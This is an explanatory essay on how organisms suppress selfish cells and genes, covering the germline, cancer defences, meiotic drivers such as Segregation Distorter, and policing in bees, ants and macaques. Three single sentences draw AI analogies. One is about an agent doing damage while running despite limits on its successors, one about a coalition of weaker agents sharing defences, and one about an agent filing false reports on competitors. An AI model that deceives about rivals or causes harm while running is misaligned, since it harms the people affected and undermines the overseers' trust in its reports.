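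In *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001), Michod and Roze treat the germline as one form of conflict mediation, by which they mean the evolution of genes that increase cooperation by changing how a group of cells forms or develops. *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (Michod, 2022) describes their main model, in which each body grows from one cell and every cell either cooperates or defects. Defectors divide 10% faster, and at each division a cooperator has a 0.3% chance of mutating into a defector. Mutations in the other direction are rare enough to ignore. Bodies with more cooperators produce more offspring.

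Suppose that cooperators double in number once per unit of time. If *xₜ* is the number of defectors per cooperator after *t* units, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{2^{0.1}\,x_t + 0.003}{0.997}$$

The factor 2^0.1 comes from the defectors' faster division, 0.003 is the share of new mutants, and 0.997 is the share of cooperators that remain. A body that starts from one cooperator and grows for 40 units ends up about 41% defectors. Michod and Roze then introduce a second gene, which sets apart a germline that divides for only 5 units. Defectors make up less than 2% of this germline, so nearly all the offspring start from a cooperator. The new gene has a drawback, but it still spreads through the population within 60 generations because it tends to be inherited together with cooperation. The frequency of cooperators rises from almost zero to more than 90%.

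The same approach works for other conflict mediators, including cells that police their neighbours, programmed cell death and a fixed body size. The model shows that conflict could be enough to favour a germline, but not that it was the cause, because the model's germline cells divide less, and fewer divisions mean fewer harmful mutations of every kind.

Protection from mutation is therefore an obvious rival explanation. *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* starts from the fact that most mutations are harmful, so selection should keep their number in the germline low whether or not they make cells selfish. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* applies a similar idea to mitochondria, which have their own DNA. When errors in copying this DNA are rare, many rounds of cell division help by sorting good and bad mitochondria into different cells, so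 that selection can remove the bad ones. This favours making eggs and sperm late. When errors are common, further divisions do more harm than good, which favours early sequestration.

A third explanation is division of labour. In the volvocine algae, a group of green algae, a cell cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. *Gonium*, which forms simple colonies, has only one kind of cell, which must switch between the two tasks. *Volvox*, which has a more complex body, has some cells for swimming and others for reproduction, and can grow much larger. Early sequestration may also free the remaining cells to specialise, since they no longer have to keep the ability to make every part of a new animal.

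Any explanation has to account for the many organisms that do not set aside a germline early. In plants, sponges and the group that contains corals and *Hydra*, the same stem cells can produce both body tissue and reproductive cells in the adult. If competition between cells were as dangerous as Buss's argument implies, cells that compete to enter the next generation should be common in these organisms. Apart from cancer, Howe and colleagues found only one animal in which researchers have seen this happen, the colonial sea squirt *Botryllus*. When two colonies fuse, some strains stop building the shared body and live only in its blood and reproductive organs. But fusion brings together cells from different parents, so the sea squirt is weak evidence about conflict in a body that grew from one egg.

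Organisms that set aside their germline late can still have protection against rogue cells. Plants limit cell divisions in the growing tips that form flowers, and each branch grows from one or a few cells, which creates a bottleneck within the plant. These substitutes for early sequestration weaken the objection to Buss, but they also mean that a protected germline is only one way to solve the problem.

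Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae to see whether early germline sequestration or a strict single-cell bottleneck goes with a more complex body. Organisms that sequestered their germline early had more cell types for their size. A strict bottleneck in every generation made no significant difference to the number of cells or cell types. The link with early sequestration came almost entirely from animals and disappeared when they were excluded. The only other group in the data to have evolved early sequestration, the volvocine algae, did not become similarly complex. The researchers could not tell whether the pattern in animals was due to less conflict or to greater freedom to specialise. Early sequestration stops somatic mutants from being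 inherited wherever it occurs, but the evidence does not establish that it evolved for that purpose.

### Why sequestration does not prevent cancer

An animal can keep a cell lineage out of the next generation without stopping its growth. A lung tumour, for example, has no route into the eggs or sperm, but it can still kill the animal. Similarly, a rule that prevented an AI agent from passing anything on to its successors would not stop the agent from doing damage while it was running.

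Howe and colleagues argue that this makes cancer cells unlike egg-laying worker bees. A worker's son can pass on her tendency to lay, but tumours die with their hosts, apart from a few cancers that spread between animals. A tumour can adapt somewhat within one body, for example by becoming better at spreading to other organs, but the next animal's cancer doesn't inherit those adaptations. The body's defences, however, have improved over many generations.

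This also means cancer cells cannot evolve to acquiesce, unlike worker bees, which seem to have done so. Killing every tumour in one animal does not make its offspring's cells any less likely to mutate, so the body can't rely on deterrence and has to prevent or stop each cancer separately.

One defence is the way tissues renew themselves. A small number of stem cells produce partly specialised cells, which divide a few times and then become mature cells that no longer divide. *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution* proposes that this sequence limits selection among cells within a tissue. A mutation in a partly specialised cell usually disappears when that cell's descendants mature and die. According to Ågren and colleagues, many mutations that promote tumours in mammalian blood stem cells also make those cells more likely to become a type that does not divide, and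 healthy stem cells then replace them. Some tissues can also push out clumps of cancerous cells.

Programmed cell death removes faulty cells. Damage to a cell's DNA can set off a series of reactions that kill the cell, and the gene *TP53* is central to this response. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement because the restraint comes from the cell's own genes. No other cell has to recognise the danger, but the process can fail if a mutation disables the machinery that carries it out. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* discusses two hypotheses about when programmed cell death arose, one placing it in early single-celled life and the other with multicellularity.

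The immune system checks cells from the outside, so it does not depend on a faulty cell's cooperation. Immune cells can recognise and destroy tumour cells, which is the closest thing in a body to worker policing. Immune cells leave no descendants in the next generation, but evolution favours this work because the germline they protect carries copies of their genes. Their main difficulty is that a tumour grows from the body's own cells and may look much like healthy tissue.

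### Do larger animals get more cancer?

If every cell had the same chance of becoming cancerous, large animals would get much more cancer than small ones. Tollis, Boddy and Maley (2017), in *Peto's Paradox*, recount how the epidemiologist Richard Peto noticed that humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, but their risk of cancer is not hugely greater. Within our own species, however, taller people do get more cancer.

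Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates the size of the puzzle with a simple formula. If each of *C* cells has a chance *p* of becoming malignant over some period, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^C$$

If *p* is one in a million, an animal of 10,000 cells has a 1% chance of cancer. An animal of three million cells, which is still tiny, has a 95% chance.

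Real cancer rates are far from this. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton et al., 2025) compiled 16,049 post-mortem examinations of animals from 292 species, mostly in zoos. In the median species, 3.2% of animals had malignant tumours, according to AACR's *Bigger, Heavier Animals May Get More Cancer Than Others*. Rates varied widely between species and did not simply follow size. A preprint of the 2025 paper gives a rate of 63% for tumours of all kinds in ferrets, but less than 1.3% in the much larger common porpoise.

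In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) used these records for 263 species, found that larger species do get more cancer, and concluded that the paradox is false. But their estimates imply that doubling the mass of a bird or mammal raises the expected number of malignant cases by only about 9%. Simons replied that the increase they found, from roughly 2.5% to 7% of animals across a roughly 3,000-fold range of body mass, is far too small to resolve the paradox. Simons's reading is better because Peto asked why large animals do not get *enormously* more cancer, and a small increase leaves nearly all of the gap between expected and observed cancer unexplained.

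Even the small increase is uncertain. In *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (2025), Dujon, Biro and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets and found that malignant tumours were slightly more common in larger mammals, but deaths from cancer were slightly less common. Larger animals may be able to survive larger tumours, or may get better care in zoos. Many species had only 30 or 40 post-mortem examinations, too few to measure a rate of a few per cent with any precision. Life in a zoo may also change an animal's risk of cancer.

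Slower mutation explains part of the gap. *From mice to humans* describes a study of 16 mammal species by Cagan and colleagues, which found that cells in longer-lived species gained fewer mutations per year, so the total per cell at the end of life was similar across species. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that mutation burden varied only threefold, while body mass varied 40,000-fold. Because a large animal has more cells, it still ends up with far more mutated cells than a small one. It must therefore also be better at stopping those cells from forming tumours, or its tumours must take more mutations to start.

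Butler and colleagues found indirect evidence that such defences evolve along with size. Birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly had less cancer than others of the same mass. For the Asian elephant, this history was associated with a 56% lower predicted rate, about what they would expect in an animal a tenth of its size. Elephants have around 20 copies of *TP53*, where humans have one, and elephant cells kill themselves more readily when their DNA is damaged.

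Quicker cell death does not seem to be a general explanation for how large animals avoid cancer. *Cancer's reach across the animal kingdom* (ASU News, 2024) describes experiments that exposed cells from various species to radiation and chemotherapy. The strength of the cells' response did not track how common cancer was in each species. Bats live long and get little cancer, yet Simons notes that their cells have only limited barriers of their own against excessive growth. Their strong immune systems may compensate.

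The bowhead whale, which can live for more than 200 years, lacks the elephant's extra copies of *TP53*. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) discusses experiments by Firsanov and colleagues in which the whale's cells needed fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But the whale's cells were better at repairing broken DNA, and its tumours contained fewer mutations than human or mouse tumours. The whale seems to avoid cancer mainly by preventing mutations rather than by withstanding them.

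## How can many weak genes suppress one strong selfish gene?

Setting the germline apart keeps a mutant skin cell's genes out of the next generation, but it does not help against a selfish gene the animal inherited, because the germ cells carry that gene too. Meiotic drivers, which get into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm, are one example.

### How a driver disables rival sperm

One of the best-studied drivers is *Segregation Distorter*, or SD, in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It is a set of linked genes on the fly's second chromosome. A male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary one can pass SD to all of his offspring.

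The damaging gene is an extra, shortened copy of *RanGAP*, whose protein helps control what enters the cell nucleus. Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, explain that the protein from the shortened copy ends up inside the nucleus and disrupts transport into it. A developing sperm normally replaces the proteins around its DNA with protamines, which pack the DNA tightly. In males with SD, this replacement fails in many sperm, which never become functional. Sperm are vulnerable if their second chromosome has many repeats of a short sequence called *Responder*. Chromosomes with fewer than about 100 repeats, including SD chromosomes, are immune.

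Nobody yet knows why the repeats make a sperm vulnerable, and the reason may differ between versions of SD. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two SD chromosomes that share the damaging gene but differ elsewhere. Testes with the first chromosome contained about half the usual amount of small RNA molecules made from *Responder*, and raising the output of *Responder* RNA weakened the drive. Neither effect appeared with the second chromosome. Deleting the damaging gene from the first chromosome cut that chromosome's share of offspring from nearly all to 54%.

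Fewer than 10% of the chromosomes in any wild population are SD, although a gene that gets into all of a male's offspring might be expected to spread through the whole species. To find out why, Chang, Handler and colleagues crossed SD into 90 inbred strains from North Carolina, and reported the results in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (2025). Only two strains seemed to have an immune *Responder*. Of the other 88, 74 carried something that reduced SD's share of offspring below 90%. This threshold includes weak suppression, but many strains brought the share close to one half. The suppressors were on several chromosomes, and the X chromosome alone had more than one kind.

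The researchers traced one strong suppressor to a small region of the X. Males with SD but without this suppressor averaged 104 offspring, and males with both averaged 225. The suppressor therefore benefits directly, by saving sperm that would otherwise die. SD reached nearly all of the 104 offspring without the suppressor and only about 55% of the 225 with it, or roughly 124, so killing the other sperm did not give SD more descendants in this test. SD gains only when the surviving sperm fertilise eggs that the dead ones would have fertilised, as can happen when a male makes more sperm than he needs.

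Suppression is probably only one of the reasons SD is rare. SD chromosomes also tend to accumulate harmful mutations because they contain inversions, which are stretches of reversed DNA that stop the chromosomes from exchanging genes with ordinary ones. And suppressors are common in some populations without SD, such as one in Texas, so some suppressors may have arisen for reasons unrelated to SD.

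### The parliament of genes

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a general explanation for why selfish genes so rarely take control of an organism, which Scott and West (2019) restate in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A selfish gene harms most of the other genes in the body, so natural selection favors genes that suppress it, and the genes it harms vastly outnumber it. Leigh called the few genes that benefit a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth". An essay with the same title as Scott and West's paper traces the parliament metaphor to Leigh's 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

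A single suppressor gene can be enough to stop a selfish gene, so the metaphor of genes voting or combining their strength is slightly misleading. Having many genes helps because a useful mutation can occur in any of thousands of them, and selection then spreads it through the population. A coalition of weaker AI agents would have this advantage only if a defence that one agent found could spread to the others.

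Scott and West turned the argument into a mathematical model. They consider a "trait distorter", a gene that gets into more offspring by pushing some trait of the organism away from its best value. Let *d* be the strength of the distortion, *t* the resulting bias in inheritance and *c*ₜ the fraction of fitness the organism loses. An organism with one copy of the distorter passes it to a fraction (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring. In a large population that mates at random, the distorter spreads if

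$$c_t < t\,(1-c_t)$$

A suppressor on another chromosome switches the distorter off completely but reduces its carrier's fitness by a fraction *c*ₛ. Once the distorter is common, the suppressor spreads if

$$c_s < c_t$$

In one of the paper's examples, *t* equals *d*, *c*ₜ is half of *d* and *c*ₛ is 0.1. A weak distorter with *d* = 0.1 gets into 55% of offspring and lowers fitness by 5%. Suppressing it would lower fitness by 10%, so the distorter persists. A strong distorter with *d* = 0.6 gets into 80% of offspring and lowers fitness by 30%. Organisms with the suppressor then have a fitness of 0.9 instead of 0.7, so the suppressor's frequency at first grows by about 29% per generation. The suppressor spreads only when *d* is above 0.2, because only then does the distorter lower fitness by more than suppression does.

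Weak distorters can evolve to become stronger. A mutant that distorts slightly more gets into more offspring and replaces the original. In this example, selection keeps favouring stronger mutants until *d* reaches 1, but a suppressor begins to spread once *d* exceeds 0.2. Selection on the distorter therefore leads to its suppression, unless the distorter's optimal strength harms the organism less than suppression would.

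Whether the distorter survives depends on when the suppressor is active. If the suppressor is active only when the distorter is present, suppression reduces the fitness only of organisms that carry the distorter, so the distorter disappears. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter can persist with its effect hidden. Crosses between fruit fly species sometimes produce far more daughters than sons because they separate hidden distorters from their suppressors.

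All this assumes that a suppressor eventually arises. To allow for the wait, Scott and West let new distorters and suppressors appear repeatedly. Let *θ* be the fraction of genes in the cabal, and *ρ*ᴅ and *ρ*ₛ the rates at which a gene gives rise to a distorter or a suppressor. For distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, the average distortion over long periods is about

$$d\,\frac{\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

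The fraction is the average wait for a suppressor divided by the average time between new distorters, which gives the share of time a distorter is unchecked. In women, the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of the genome. With *d* = 0.6, the average distortion is only 0.025 if suppressors arise as readily as distorters, and 0.25 if they arise a tenth as readily. The size of the genome makes no difference, because doubling it doubles the supply of both distorters and suppressors. The majority's protection therefore depends on its share of the genome and how readily suppressors arise.

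The model does not cover SD, because SD gains by killing rival sperm, not by changing how the fly behaves or develops, and any harm to the fly is also bad for SD. A driver on the X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y fits the model better, because it skews the sex ratio against the interests of most other genes. The evidence on X-linked drivers mostly agrees with the model. In wild populations of *Drosophila simulans*, stronger distortion is associated with stronger suppression, and laboratory populations of two fly species have evolved suppressors of X-linked drivers.

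### Silencing transposons and separating mitochondria

Scott and West assume that suppression reduces fitness by a small, fixed amount, based on how cells silence genes with small RNA molecules. Cells silence transposable elements, or transposons, in the same way. Flies make small RNAs from transposon fragments in certain regions of their DNA. These RNAs match the sequence of active transposons and guide the cell's machinery to shut them down. Because this can happen before a transposon makes any protein, the loss of fitness from suppression need not rise with the damage the transposon would have done. Ågren and colleagues report that American populations of *D. melanogaster* evolved small-RNA silencing of one transposon, the P element, in less than 40 years.

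Selfish mitochondria can be controlled without a gene that detects or suppresses them. Mitochondria multiply inside the cell, so if a fertilised egg received them from both parents, a strain that copied itself faster could displace the other even if it supplied less energy. Inheritance from one parent prevents this by keeping the two strains apart. In a mathematical model by Ågren and colleagues, the fusion of equal-sized sex cells favoured selfish mitochondria, and one-parent inheritance then evolved in response. The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* gets its mitochondria from one mating type and its chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis, from the other, so it may have resolved two such conflicts separately.

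But one-parent inheritance creates a new conflict. Mitochondria inherited only through the mother gain nothing from a plant's pollen, and several mitochondrial genes make plants male-sterile. Genes in the nucleus, which also pass through pollen, have evolved to restore fertility. In the monkey flower *Mimulus guttatus*, this sterility seldom appears in the wild, but crosses with a related species reveal it. One-parent inheritance removed competition between mitochondrial strains, but nuclear genes still had to evolve to suppress the strain that remained.

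### Policing without obedience

A gene that restrains others does not necessarily restrain itself. Plasmids, small and usually circular pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria, illustrate this. They produce an inhibitor that slows the copying of every plasmid in the cell, so copying slows as plasmids become more numerous. In *The Evolution of Collective Restraint*, Kentzoglanakis, García López and colleagues (2013) built a mathematical model in which policing (how much inhibitor a plasmid makes) and obedience (how strongly its own copying responds to the inhibitor) can evolve separately. A third trait sets how fast the plasmid copies itself without the inhibitor.

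Within one cell, a plasmid does best by policing heavily and obeying little, because it slows down its neighbours while its own descendants fill the cell. Yet in 50 simulations that began with neither policing nor obedience, both evolved. A cell full of disobedient plasmids uses too much energy maintaining them, grows slowly and leaves fewer daughter cells. The model's plasmids cannot move to another cell, so they decline along with their host. Plasmids in the same cell were also close relatives, and their traits varied about ten times less within cells than between them. Most of the variation that selection could act on was therefore between cells, where obedience is an advantage.

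This control was stable. When the researchers mixed plasmids that ignored the inhibitor with plasmids that obeyed it in the same cells, the disobedient ones quickly disappeared. When they made the inhibitor a greater burden on the cell, policing declined but obedience rose slightly. The weak point is the assumption that plasmids do not spread between cells. Many real plasmids can spread to neighbouring bacteria, so they depend less on their host's survival, and Kentzoglanakis and colleagues expect their copying to be less well controlled.

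### When does the majority fail?

Leigh's argument requires the many genes to share an interest, but some conflicts split the genome in half. In a mammal fetus, genes from the father favour taking more of the mother's resources than genes from the mother do, because her later offspring may have a different father. *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict* (Kennedy and Higginson, 2025) models this as a tug-of-war in which pulling harder puts the fetus at risk. If siblings always have different fathers, the outcome lies 40% of the way from the division favoured by the mother's genes to the one favoured by the father's genes (50% would be an even compromise). This falls to 25% if a later sibling can recover everything that a damaged fetus loses, because the mother's genes then have less to lose, as that sibling may carry them too. Neither side has a majority, so counting genes cannot predict the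 winner. The model still needs testing in animals.

A suppressor also doesn't have to serve the common interest. In fission yeast, a family of drivers called *wtf* genes exposes all of a parent's spores, the yeast's equivalent of sperm and eggs, to a poison. Only the spores that inherit the driver make the antidote. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* (Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders, 2018) describes a suppressor that makes an antidote but no poison. It rescues only the spores that inherit it, so it weakens the driver while ending up in more than its fair share of the survivors.

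Even when most genes would benefit from suppressing a driver, a suppressor may take a long time to evolve. Over the past two decades, an X-linked driver called *Paris* has spread from southeast Africa through populations of *D. simulans*, leaving them with too few males. Suppressors followed within a few years and restored the sex ratio. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, contrast this with a driver in *D. pseudoobscura* whose male carriers father only daughters. That driver is more than a million years old and reaches a frequency of about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico. Large studies in four different decades found no suppressor, though they should have detected one if it existed.

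The species can evolve suppressors, since an isolated subspecies has completely suppressed a younger driver. Price and colleagues suggest that the old driver may have survived many rounds of suppression and become too complex to stop easily. It lies within inversions that lock together more than 2,100 genes, any of which could contribute. But they note that genes that once defeated suppressors should decay once those suppressors are gone. The mouse *t*-haplotype has a similar structure. According to the biologist Robert Trivers, this driver gets into 90% of a male's offspring and acquired four inversions over roughly 3 million years. Price and colleagues know of no suppressor for it either.

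These cases show that strong drivers are not always suppressed, but Scott and West claim only that suppression is the most common outcome. Known drivers are also a biased sample, because an unsuppressed driver is much easier to notice than a suppressed one. A driver can also fail to take over without a suppressor. For example, males with the *D. pseudoobscura* driver make fewer sperm, which may put them at a disadvantage when females mate with several males.

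A driver may also change its method faster than suppressors can evolve to counter it. Scott and West assume that a suppressor works equally well against stronger mutants of the same distorter, which is reasonable for small changes but not for a new mechanism. De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues found that *wtf* genes have kept their ability to drive for more than 100 million years (*The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*, 2022). Each strain of one yeast species has 4 to 14 likely drivers, along with 9 to 17 related genes that make only antidotes. De Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the family survives because its members keep duplicating and exchanging parts.

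In *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether exchanging parts between *wtf* genes can create a new driver by joining parts of two of them in four ways. One combination produced a poison that its own antidote neutralised but neither parent gene's antidote could. However, they ran that test in baker's yeast, and a similar gene did not drive when they built it into fission yeast.

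A mouse element called HEX may have made a larger change. *A Vertebrate Toxin-Antidote System That Sabotages Mouse Embryogenesis* (Silva, Skinner and colleagues, 2026) showed that mothers with one copy of HEX put a toxin into all their eggs, and that embryos with HEX make extra antidote. About half of the other embryos die, which raises HEX's share of offspring to 65%. When the researchers bred HEX into a different mouse subspecies, the advantage vanished, apparently because that subspecies packs the element's DNA tightly and keeps it from making extra toxin. But some populations of the same subspecies carry a rearranged HEX that gets into more than half of the eggs by exploiting the cell division that forms them, so silencing the toxin would not stop it. Silva and colleagues suggest that HEX escaped suppression in this way.

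## What happens when some members are stronger than others?

Thousands of genes can hold a driver in check because a suppressor may arise in any of them. In an animal group, outnumbering an opponent is only one way to prevail. In *Reproductive conflicts in social animals*, Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks (2003) note that models of conflict over reproduction usually assume which party is in control. They argue that biologists should also ask who has power, because theory about what each party would prefer cannot show which one will get its way. Some sources of power are general, such as having better information than an opponent. Others depend on the biology of a species. For example, a bee can eat a rival's egg minutes after it is laid, but most mammals carry their embryos inside the body, where rivals cannot reach them.

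### Who controls the food?

Honeybee workers use food to control which larvae become queens, but workers of the stingless bees *Melipona* lose that control because they seal each cell once they have stocked it. *Tragedy of the commons in Melipona bees* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2004) reports that 5–16% of female *Melipona* become queens, compared with about 0.02% of female honeybees.

Weaker incentives do not explain why so few honeybee larvae become queens. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so a larva that becomes a surplus queen harms less closely related bees, and Wenseleers and Ratnieks report that 56% of females would ideally become queens if larvae could choose. Queens are also rare in the stingless bee *Tetragonisca angustula*, whose workers rear them in special cells. Only about 0.02% of its females become queens, so the rarity of honeybee queens does not reflect a general difference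 between honeybees and stingless bees.

Kinship does restrain *Melipona* larvae to some extent. Surplus queens do no work, so the colony raises fewer males. A larva loses more if those males would have been her nephews, because she is more closely related to nephews than to brothers. Larvae should therefore be less likely to become queens in species whose workers produce many of the males. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found this pattern in the four species with suitable data. In *M. beecheii*, where all the males are the queen's sons, 15.8% of females became queens. The figures were 8.6% and 7.1% in two species where queens and workers both produce males, and 5.1% in *M. favosa*, where nearly all the males are workers' sons. Although four species is a very small sample, kinship seems to make a threefold difference to the proportion of queens, while workers' control of food makes a difference of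 at least 250-fold.

Darchen and Delage-Darchen (1975), in *Contribution a l'étude d'une abeille du Mexique*, gave a different account of how *Melipona* larvae become queens. They underfed larvae of *M. beecheii* and concluded that food determines whether a larva becomes a queen, much as it does in honeybees. If so, the workers could prevent the surplus of queens by changing what they put in each cell. But they rear the surplus queens and then kill them, which suggests that they cannot control the larvae this way.

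In some ant colonies, queens compete for rank and workers enforce the result. Nests of *Leptothorax acervorum* in the mountains of central Spain contain several queens, but usually only one lays eggs. In *Queen dominance and worker policing control reproduction in a threatened ant*, Trettin, Haubner and colleagues (2011) watched the queens establish a rank order through ritual fights, such as rapid boxing with their antennae. Workers attacked queens more violently, pulling them by the legs and driving some out of the nest, and three queens died. How often workers fed and groomed a queen predicted whether she would later lay eggs, and her rank among the queens predicted it less reliably. The number of times workers attacked her did not predict it.

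Trettin and colleagues suggest that once a queen has won dominance, the workers act as her "agents", whether or not she is their mother. An earlier study of Spanish colonies attributed the outcome to the workers' aggression alone, but it apparently did not count antennal boxing.

### Why the strongest may do most of the policing

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, extended the earlier model of mutual policing to groups whose members have unequal resources. The fitness of member *j* is

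$$w_j = (k_j - c a_j - d z_j)\left[\bar a + (1-\bar a)\frac{z_j}{\bar z}\right]\left[1-(1-\bar a)\bar z\right]$$

where *kⱼ* is that member's resources, which average 1 across the group. Each unit of policing (*aⱼ*) uses up *c* of them, and each unit of competition (*zⱼ*) uses up *d*. The two factors in square brackets are the member's share of what the group produces and the group's overall success, as in the original model.

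Policing makes the group more successful, and this success multiplies whatever resources a member has left. A member with more left gains more from the same improvement, so it does best to keep policing until it has no more left than anyone else. If *a*\* is the investment of an average member, a member whose resources differ from the average by *δⱼ* invests

$$a_j = a^* + \frac{\delta_j}{c}$$

Dividing by a small *c* turns slight differences in strength into large differences in policing. Suppose that *c* is 0.1 and that an average member has 1 unit of resources and would invest 0.75 in policing. Half the group has 1.075 units each, and the other half has 0.925. Each stronger member invests 1.5, which uses 0.15 units and leaves it with 0.925. The weaker members invest nothing, so the stronger half does all the policing and ends up with the same resources as the weaker half.

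Frank found this result by numerical calculation. When differences in resources are larger, the formula would give the weakest members a negative investment in policing. Frank expected that members below some cut-off would then do no policing, but did not prove it. The model also still assumes that policing burdens an individual less when its group is doing badly, an assumption El Mouden and colleagues later criticised.

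Gavrilets and Fortunato reach a similar conclusion in *A solution to the collective action problem in between-group conflict*. In their model, high-ranking members take more than their share within the group, but they also put more effort into fighting rival groups and often end up with fewer offspring than low-ranking members.

### What happened when the strongest macaques were away

Monkeys provide some direct evidence about strong police. Primatologists use "policing" to mean stepping into a fight without taking sides, which is broader than removing what another animal gains by selfishness. In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) studied this behavior in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques in Georgia, USA. Three high-ranking males and the top-ranking female averaged 34.5 successful interventions each, about six times the average for the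 other adults and subadults.

The researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours at a time on randomly chosen days, about once every two weeks for 20 weeks. The males could still see and hear the group but had little physical contact with it. The researchers left the female in place because removing her might have disrupted the ranks of the other females. They observed the group for 78 hours on these days and for 156 hours on days when all the animals were together.

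Without the three males, the other macaques bit one another more often and used more force when they intervened in fights. A second animal was also more likely to join an intervener in attacking one of the opponents. For the average animal, the share of conflicts followed by friendly contact fell from 25% to 17%, and grooming and play declined. No other animal policed more to make up for the males' absence.

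Flack and colleagues also credit the males with preventing conflicts, but the study's totals give this claim less support. The group had 7.1 conflicts an hour with the males and 7.3 without them, even though their absence left three fewer animals to start one. The males seem to have done more to stop fights from spreading and escalating than to prevent them.

The researchers considered whether the remaining animals were competing for the absent males' ranks. If so, low-ranking animals should have challenged their superiors more often, but they did so less. Aggression also did not rise when vets removed a sick, low-ranking female, which suggests that losing just any animal does not have the same effect. However, one low-ranking female is a weak control for three powerful males, and the experiment involved only one captive group.

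A second analysis looked at friendships. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) compared the group's behaviour on removal days with the ordinary data after deleting the three males from it. This separated the loss of the males' own relationships from changes in the others' behaviour. On removal days, the remaining animals had fewer grooming and play partners than the deletion alone would produce, and they spent more of their time near friends of their existing friends. Policing by a few males therefore seems to have made it safer for the rest of the group to mix.

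The males could do this because the others seldom fought back. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* (Krakauer, Page and Flack, 2011) defines an animal's power as how much the group agrees that the animal can use force successfully. The three males had about 24, 9 and 8 times the average power of the other mature animals. Across the group, more powerful animals met less aggression when they policed fights and were more likely to end them. The most powerful male intervened 104 times, and the researchers never saw another animal attack or threaten him for it.

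Krakauer and colleagues also built a mathematical model, based on models of immune systems, to explain how so few police could be enough. It treats aggression as spreading from one animal to another. In the model, breaking up fights nearly eliminates conflict once the number of police passes a fairly low threshold, while calming individual animals works only gradually and requires many more participants.

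The macaques fit Frank's prediction that the strong do most of the policing, but probably for a different reason. In Frank's model, a unit of policing uses the same amount of resources for everyone, and the strong can spare more. Powerful macaques seem to police because they lose almost nothing by doing it. The group also depended on a few animals, and no others took their place, at least within a day. This arrangement is not typical of primates. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* describes policing as risky and relatively rare among primates.

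### Police that break the rules

Police may also use their position for themselves, whether or not they are stronger than the animals they control. A colony of the bumblebee *Bombus terrestris* has one queen, mated once, and about 100 to 300 workers. In *Reproductive conflict in bumblebees and the evolution of worker policing*, Zanette, Miller and colleagues watched ten colonies during the late stage, when workers lay eggs. Workers laid 69% of the eggs, but the queen and other workers ate about 93% of the workers' eggs, usually within 20 minutes. The researchers saw no bee eat an egg they knew to be the queen's. When incubated, workers' eggs were about as likely to hatch as the queen's, so the bees were not just removing bad eggs.

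The queen ate 49% of the eggs that disappeared, workers seen laying eggs ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%. Many of those other workers could probably lay too, since 77% of the workers seen eating eggs had active ovaries, compared with 38% of those not seen eating any. Zanette and colleagues conclude that this policing almost certainly arose from competition between egg-laying workers. A worker that eats a rival's egg leaves more food and care for her own sons. An AI agent that filed false reports about its competitors would go further than the bees, which remove eggs that their rivals really did lay.

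Self-interest does not explain everything the workers do. Because the queen has mated only once, a worker is less closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of other workers. A worker making room for her own sons should therefore prefer to eat the queen's eggs. Workers may not do this partly because of how they recognize eggs. When Zanette and colleagues put eggs into unfamiliar colonies, the workers destroyed all 24 wax cells that workers had both built and filled. They destroyed only 67–83% of the cells if a queen had built the cell, laid the eggs or both. The queen apparently leaves a chemical on everything she touches, and the workers respond to it.

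The queen clearly gains from this policing, since about 90% of the males are her sons, but it is less certain that the colony gains. An earlier experiment found that egg-laying by workers did little or no harm to the colony's output. Selfish policing may therefore be very effective without doing the group much good.

### Can corrupt police be good for a group?

Theorists call police corrupt if they break the rule they enforce. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) revises a model of corruption that Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán published in 2011. Individuals meet in pairs, and each cooperates or defects. In the 2012 simulations, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 1.

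Punishers fine any partner that defects, including other punishers, and pay a small cost *c* each time. An ordinary defector pays a fine of *p*, but a punisher that defects pays only *q*. Corrupt punishers can keep ordinary defectors out if

$$p > q + c$$

because an ordinary defector that meets a corrupt punisher loses *p*, while a second corrupt punisher would lose *q* for its own defection and *c* for fining the other.

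With fines of *p* = 4 and *q* = 2.5, and *c* = 0.2, the population can settle at about 46% cooperators that never punish and 54% corrupt punishers. The average payoff is then just under 0.4. The group gains from corruption compared with universal defection, which would leave everyone with nothing, but it is far worse off than a group of cooperators, whose members would each get 2.

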